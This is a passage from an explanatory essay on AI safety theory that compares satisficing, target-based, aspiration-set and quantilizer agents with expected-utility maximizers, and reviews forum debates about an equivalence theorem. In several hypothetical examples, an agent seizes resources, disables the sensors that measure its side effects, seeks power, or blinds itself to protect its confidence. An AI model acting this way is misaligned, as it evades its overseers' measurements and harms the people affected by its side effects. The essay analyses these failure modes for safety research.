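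We can fix this too by combining targets, as in Bordley and LiCalzi's house example. Suppose the agent succeeds only if it stays within the limit and either it makes the paperclips or nobody needs them. If the chance that nobody needs them is 0.999, a harmless failure scores 0.999 and an accident scores 0. Recounting then scores 0.999999 and the factory scores just under 0.9995, so the agent recounts.

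This reply, however, requires the designers to get a good deal right. They must decide what counts as a side effect, what baseline to measure it against, where to set the limit, and how much worse an accident is than a failed job. The agent looks for whatever scores highest under those decisions, including any option the designers overlooked. For example, if the limit applies to what a set of sensors records, the agent can score almost 1 by seizing the resources and disabling the sensors. The reply is correct in principle, since a target-based agent with the right targets would behave well. But the same is true of any expected-utility maximizer with the right utility function, and describing the function as a target does not make it easier to find.

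### Power-seeking without maximizing

Giving up maximization may not be enough either. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that many decision rules, including some that don't maximize, lead agents to keep their options open for most goals they could be given. This happens because the rules are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

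Their simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximizer survives in the other four, or two-thirds of the cases. A satisficer that picks at random among the endings worth at least 5 always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death is one of its two acceptable endings, so it survives half the time. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximizer. An agent that picks among all three endings at random also survives two-thirds of the time, because Pac-Man stays alive in two of them.

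Turner and Tadepalli extend this to every rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, which covers both the threshold satisficer that breaks ties at random and the target-based agent. The result has several conditions:

- Gaining power must open up a larger set of outcomes, one that in effect contains copies of the smaller set.
- The agent must be able to reach those outcomes. An algorithm that never finds its way out of the first room of a video game can't be redirected to the other rooms by changing its reward.
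- The rule must be retargetable over final outcomes. An agent that always takes the same action is not retargetable at all, and Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over single actions less worrying.
- "Most" means most of the ways to shuffle a given set of utilities among the outcomes.

The last condition limits what we can infer about a particular design. If engineers only write targets of the form "at least n paperclips", most shuffles describe goals that nobody would program, such as a preference for exactly three or exactly seven. The theorem doesn't establish what share of the goals engineers would actually choose lead to power-seeking. It does give us reason to doubt that an agent is safe merely because it accepts less than the best. Turner and Tadepalli say that they have not proved that we will build power-seeking AI, and that the result is no cause for concern if the AI shares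 human interests.

### Aspiration sets

Some researchers have designed agents that have no quantity to maximize or minimize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024, slightly corrected in 2025), Dima, Fischer and colleagues give the agent a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. One of their examples is an instruction to buy a total of ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each.

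The agent needs a model of its environment, and the environment must be finite and never return to an earlier state. At each step, the agent works out which expected totals each action still allows and freely picks a candidate action. It then mixes in other actions, with probabilities that keep the overall expectation inside its aspiration set. Suppose the agent should expect 9 paperclips and its candidate leads to an expected 12. It can toss a fair coin to choose between that action and one that leads to an expected 6. After acting, it works out a new aspiration set for the state it has reached and repeats the procedure.

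Because many actions are compatible with the aspiration, the designers can use the remaining freedom for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that:

- keep the variance of the totals low;
- avoid states from which the agent could throw its environment into disorder if it malfunctioned;
- stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people.

They advise against maximizing these criteria as well, and use them only to make some actions more likely than others in a random draw. They reason that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

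This agent does not maximize P(X ≥ T). If it must expect between 8 and 10 paperclips, it rejects an option with an expected 6 and another with an expected 12, but it accepts a coin toss between them. An expected-utility maximizer never ranks a coin toss between two options above both of them. (We can always invent a target that every option is certain to meet, so that any choice counts as maximal, but then the description predicts nothing.)

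The guarantee covers only expected totals. An aspiration of 8 to 12 expected paperclips therefore permits the gamble on 10¹⁰¹, and only the extra preference for low variance counts against it. A special case of the design does better by letting the aspiration limit the probabilities of events. For example, we could require at least a 0.95 chance of nine paperclips and at most a 0.0001 chance of excessive side effects. Stopping and recounting both meet these limits, while building the factory with certainty does not. Unlike the agent with two targets, this one can't accept a higher risk of an accident in return for a better chance of paperclips. But the limits apply to its randomized plan as a whole, so it could still seize the resources about once in 10,000 times. The designers must also define the events correctly.

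### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the design, gives the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take, and picks at random from the top few per cent as ranked by expected utility. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common actions, one of which seizes resources and ranks first. A maximizer would always take that action, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% would take it with probability 0.01, ten times its share in the base distribution.

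A quantilizer can rank actions by their probability of meeting a target, but it still isn't a target-based agent. It picks actions that it has ranked as less likely to succeed than others, which a target-based agent never does.

The obvious drawback of optimizing less strongly is worse performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they did not expect the safety benefit to justify this drawback. They were more hopeful about training agents not to optimize over long time horizons, which need not hurt short-term performance.

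### Risk-sensitive satisficing

A recent learning method has an aspiration level in its formula, although its purpose is to model how animals and people choose rather than to make AI safe. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent facing a row of slot machines, each of which pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. The agent scores each machine by

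(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

and plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6. The agent has played machine A 80 times, with an average of 0.7, and machine B 20 times, with an average of 0.75. A scores 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 · 0.15 = 0.03, so the agent stays with the familiar machine. If the averages were 0.5 and 0.45, the scores would be −0.08 and −0.03, and it would try the less familiar one. It plays safe when a machine meets its aspiration and explores when none does.

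Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines and measured how much expected reward the agent lost by not always playing the best one. With an aspiration level halfway between the two best machines, the agent lost less than SAT-UCB⁺, a rival satisficing method. But only the best machine meets that level, so satisficing is the same as optimizing in this case. With an unattainable level of 1, the agent never stopped exploring, and its losses kept growing at a steady rate. A version that lowered its aspiration level based on the evidence, much as Simon's house seller does, again lost less than SAT-UCB⁺. The tests covered only machines whose odds never change.

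Whether this agent maximizes P(X ≥ T) is less clear-cut than for the other designs. It always plays the machine with the highest score, so despite its name it does maximize something. Adding the aspiration level to every score changes no choice and turns each score into an estimate of the machine's chance of paying out:

(1 − share) × (aspiration level) + share × (average reward)

If the target is a payout of 1, the agent maximizes an estimate of its chance of success. Unlike an ordinary probability judgement, this estimate can change without new evidence about the machine. Whenever the agent plays one machine, its estimates for the others drift back towards the aspiration level. In the example, the agent prefers A, while an agent that used the observed averages to maximize its chance of success on the next play would choose B.

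## Whether writing on AI safety cites the result

In the LessWrong comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong's readers described two special cases of the theorem, a fixed target and a utility function that stops rising at nine paperclips, without mentioning Castagnoli, Li Calzi or Bordley. A 2023 question on the forum, *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, and its answers don't mention them either. A LessWrong comment does cite the 1996 paper, but it is under a post about human thinking, Kaj Sotala's *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* (2009).

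| Discussion | Closest point to the theorem | Cites it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment under Sotala's post | States the full equivalence | Yes, the 1996 paper |
| *Satisficers want to become maximisers* and the comments described below | Fixed target; capped utility | No |
| The 2023 question and its answers | Asks for a link between satisficing and maximizing | No |

Three discussions on one forum are too small a sample to settle whether research papers on quantilizers, aspiration sets or risk-averse AI cite the theorem. But we can still use them to ask what people thinking about satisficing AI would have gained from knowing it.

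### A comment about human heuristics

Sotala summarized a 1996 article by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who argued that people reason well with simple rules because an ideal reasoner's calculations would take too long. Their main example is Take the Best, a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. If they have heard of both, they go through clues in order of usefulness, such as whether a city has a football team, and stop at the first clue that favours one city. In a simulation with 83 cities, the rule was right 65.8% of the time, which tied with the best of five rival methods, and it used far fewer clues.

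This is satisficing in Simon's sense, since the point is to stop searching early. A commenter added, as an aside, that satisficing is "in a certain technical sense" equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The commenter gave the formula, with V for the target, and cited Castagnoli and Li Calzi. Maximizing the probability of exceeding V, the commenter wrote, "looks quite like satisficing", except that the agent is unsure of the correct threshold. The comment does not mention AI.

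The theorem does not cover all the rules in the post. One variant of Take the Best picks its clues at random, and was still right 64.5% of the time. Suppose one city has only a football team, another only a university and a third only an airport. Depending on which clues it picks, the rule can rank the first city above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. An agent with an independent target can't produce such a cycle, because each option has a single probability of success.

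### Examining options one at a time

Another reader objected that the equivalence might fail if the agent examines its options in sequence. When an agent is fairly sure of its target, many options have a high chance of success, so it might take an early one that an expected-utility maximizer would turn down. The first commenter asked where expected utility and the probability of meeting the target could differ, given that they are equal. The objector then conceded that for the agent to choose differently, it must not only examine options in sequence but also accept any option whose probability of success is high enough, instead of seeking the highest.

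This is right, as an example shows. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60, and somebody offers the agent 58, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent refuses, it will get 60 with probability 0.6 and 56 with probability 0.4. Refusing therefore succeeds with probability

0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92

The target-based agent refuses the 58, and so does an expected-utility maximizer with the matching utility function, because both do the same calculation. A threshold satisficer with a level of 0.85 accepts it.

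The objector also argued that if the target is known, two options that are both certain to meet it can have different expected utilities. That can happen only if the expected utilities come from a utility function that doesn't match the target. For a fixed target of 50, the matching function is 1 from 50 upwards, so a sure 60 and a sure 80 both have a utility of 1.

### The $200 example

The objector made the same mistake in a more elaborate counterexample. The target is a normally distributed amount of money with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. The agent can choose between $200 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $2,100.

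The sure $200 is ten standard deviations above the average target, so it is almost certain to succeed. In the gamble, $100 meets the target half the time and $2,100 practically always, so the probability of success is 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.55. A target-based agent therefore takes the $200. The objector compared this with an agent whose utility function is U(x) = x. For that agent, the $200 has a utility of 200 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 2,100 = 300, so it takes the gamble. The objector concluded that satisficing and maximizing can differ.

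But the theorem doesn't equate these two agents. The utility function and the target's distribution determine each other, and U(x) = x doesn't correspond to a bell curve around $100. If outcomes run from $0 to $2,100, rescaling U gives x/2,100, the cumulative distribution of a target equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The sure $200 then meets the target with probability 200/2,100, or about 0.095, and the gamble with probability 0.9 · 100/2,100 + 0.1 · 1, or about 0.143. The bell curve corresponds to a different utility function, which is nearly 0 at $70, 0.5 at $100 and nearly 1 at $130.

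| | Sure $200 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with U(x) = x | 200 | 300 | Gamble |
| Chance of meeting the matching uniform target | 0.095 | 0.143 | Gamble |
| Chance of meeting the bell-curve target | almost 1 | 0.55 | Sure $200 |
| Expected utility with the matching S-shaped function | almost 1 | 0.55 | Sure $200 |

The two measures also agree when U(x) = x², although the objector thought this utility function would make the conflict worse. It does widen the gap between the two agents, but the target that matches it is more likely to be high than low. The $200 meets that target with probability 0.009, and the gamble meets it with probability 0.102.

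The first commenter replied that V is an amount of money, like the outcome, and asked the objector to write everything out in mathematics. The objector then realized they had misread V as a threshold of utility. They thanked the commenter and said the result was useful for some research they were doing.

They also wondered whether the equivalence might hold for a utility threshold after all, since they could find no counterexample. The same two options are a counterexample if U(x) = x/2,100 and the utility threshold is fixed at 0.09, which corresponds to $189. The $200 is certain to pass this threshold and the gamble passes with probability 0.1, but the gamble has the higher expected utility. The equivalence does hold if every utility threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is how the proof defines its target.

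### What Armstrong's commenters worked out for themselves

One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested a satisficer that maximizes the probability that its utility exceeds a certain value. The reply was the point Arrow made in 1951, that such an agent maximizes the expectation of a two-valued utility. If the commenters had known the theorem, they could have added that leaving the AI unsure of the value would not stop it from being a maximizer.

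The theorem would also have clarified a later exchange about bounded utility. A commenter distinguished a utility function that stops rising at a cutoff from one such as x/(x + 1), which rises forever but never reaches 1. If the cutoff is nine paperclips, the target is never more than nine, and a tenth paperclip is useful only as insurance against a miscount. With x/(x + 1), the target could be any size. It has a 10% chance of being more than nine and a 1% chance of being more than 99, so another paperclip always improves the agent's chance of meeting it.

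In the same exchange, the commenter proposed a utility of 1 if the *expected* number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong answered that agents of this sort are just maximizers with bounded utility, which would be true if the rule applied to the actual number. Because it applies to the expected number, the agent behaves like the ones with aspiration sets. It accepts a coin toss between 5 and 14 paperclips but rejects a sure 5 and a sure 14, so no uncertain target matches its preferences. The commenters needed only von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom to see this.

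Another commenter asked about an agent that has to satisfice several things at once. The reply was that this reduces to the ordinary case if the agent subtracts each required level from the matching utility, takes the smaller difference, and requires its expected value to be above zero. But this rule can reject an option that meets every requirement in expectation. Suppose the agent must expect more than 9 paperclips and more than 9 staples, and a coin toss yields either 11 paperclips and 8 staples or 8 paperclips and 11 staples. The agent expects 9.5 of each, which meets both requirements, but the smaller difference is always −1, so the combined rule rejects the toss. The work on several targets distinguishes meeting each target from meeting all of them together. If the agent wants at least nine of each, the toss meets each target half the time and never meets both.

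Some of the worries in the thread would have remained. One commenter pointed out that an easy way to satisfice may be to build a maximizing helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may keep going after the satisficer has met its target. Designers could define the target so that this counts as failure, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to describe every such helper in advance.

Another exchange concerned an AI that must never let its expected utility fall below a set level. One participant replied that the AI would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached that level, so that no new information could lower its estimate. Suppose such an AI is 95% sure that it has made enough paperclips and must stay at least 90% sure. A recount has a 5% chance of revealing a shortage, so the AI refuses to look. A target-based agent that can repair a shortage would rather recount, because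 finding and fixing one would raise its chance of success. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either agent, but it helps distinguish a goal about paperclips from a goal about the AI's own confidence.

### The 2023 question

The 2023 question defines a satisficer as an agent that takes the first action it finds with an expected utility above a threshold. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is ½. The questioner asked whether a maximizer with some other utility function would behave in the same way.

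They had already ruled out capping utility at ½, since an agent that maximizes the expected value of min(U, ½) is an ordinary maximizer with "the usual alignment problems". By the theorem, the cap lowers the target, but the agent still maximizes its chance of meeting it. For example, if U(x) = √(x/100), the capped function levels off at x = 25. Rescaled, it becomes √(x/25) up to that point, which describes a target that is never above 25, while the original could be as high as 100.

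The questioner also mentioned a trivial solution, a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent acts as the satisficer would and 0 otherwise. They found this uninteresting because the function contains a description of the satisficer, and they hoped for something more compact.

One person suggested quantilizers. The questioner said that a quantilizer maximizes expected utility subject to a constraint on possible costs, and saw no way to write that constraint into the utility function. The person who had suggested them replied that satisficers have no standard definition, and that the question seemed underspecified without a rule for choosing among acceptable options.

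The questioner's own definition does fix the choice, though, because the agent takes the first acceptable option it finds. That is enough to show that no utility function over outcomes alone will work in every case. Suppose the satisficer can find three options:

- a good outcome for sure, with utility 0.9;
- a poor outcome for sure, with utility 0.3;
- a coin toss between the two, with expected utility 0.6.

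The good outcome and the coin toss are both acceptable, so the satisficer takes whichever it finds first. A maximizer could copy this only if its new utility function scored the two equally. The satisficer also takes the good outcome over the poor one in either order, so the new function must score the poor outcome lower. The coin toss's score is the average of the good and poor outcomes' scores, so it must be lower than the good outcome's score. No utility function can meet both requirements, so a maximizer can't copy the satisficer.

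It would have been wrong to cite the theorem as this proof, because it converts a maximizer into a target-based agent, while the questioner wanted to convert a threshold satisficer into a maximizer. The questioner had expected a useful equivalence to make alignment seem harder. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's equivalence gives no reason to think alignment is harder, because every agent it covers was already a maximizer.
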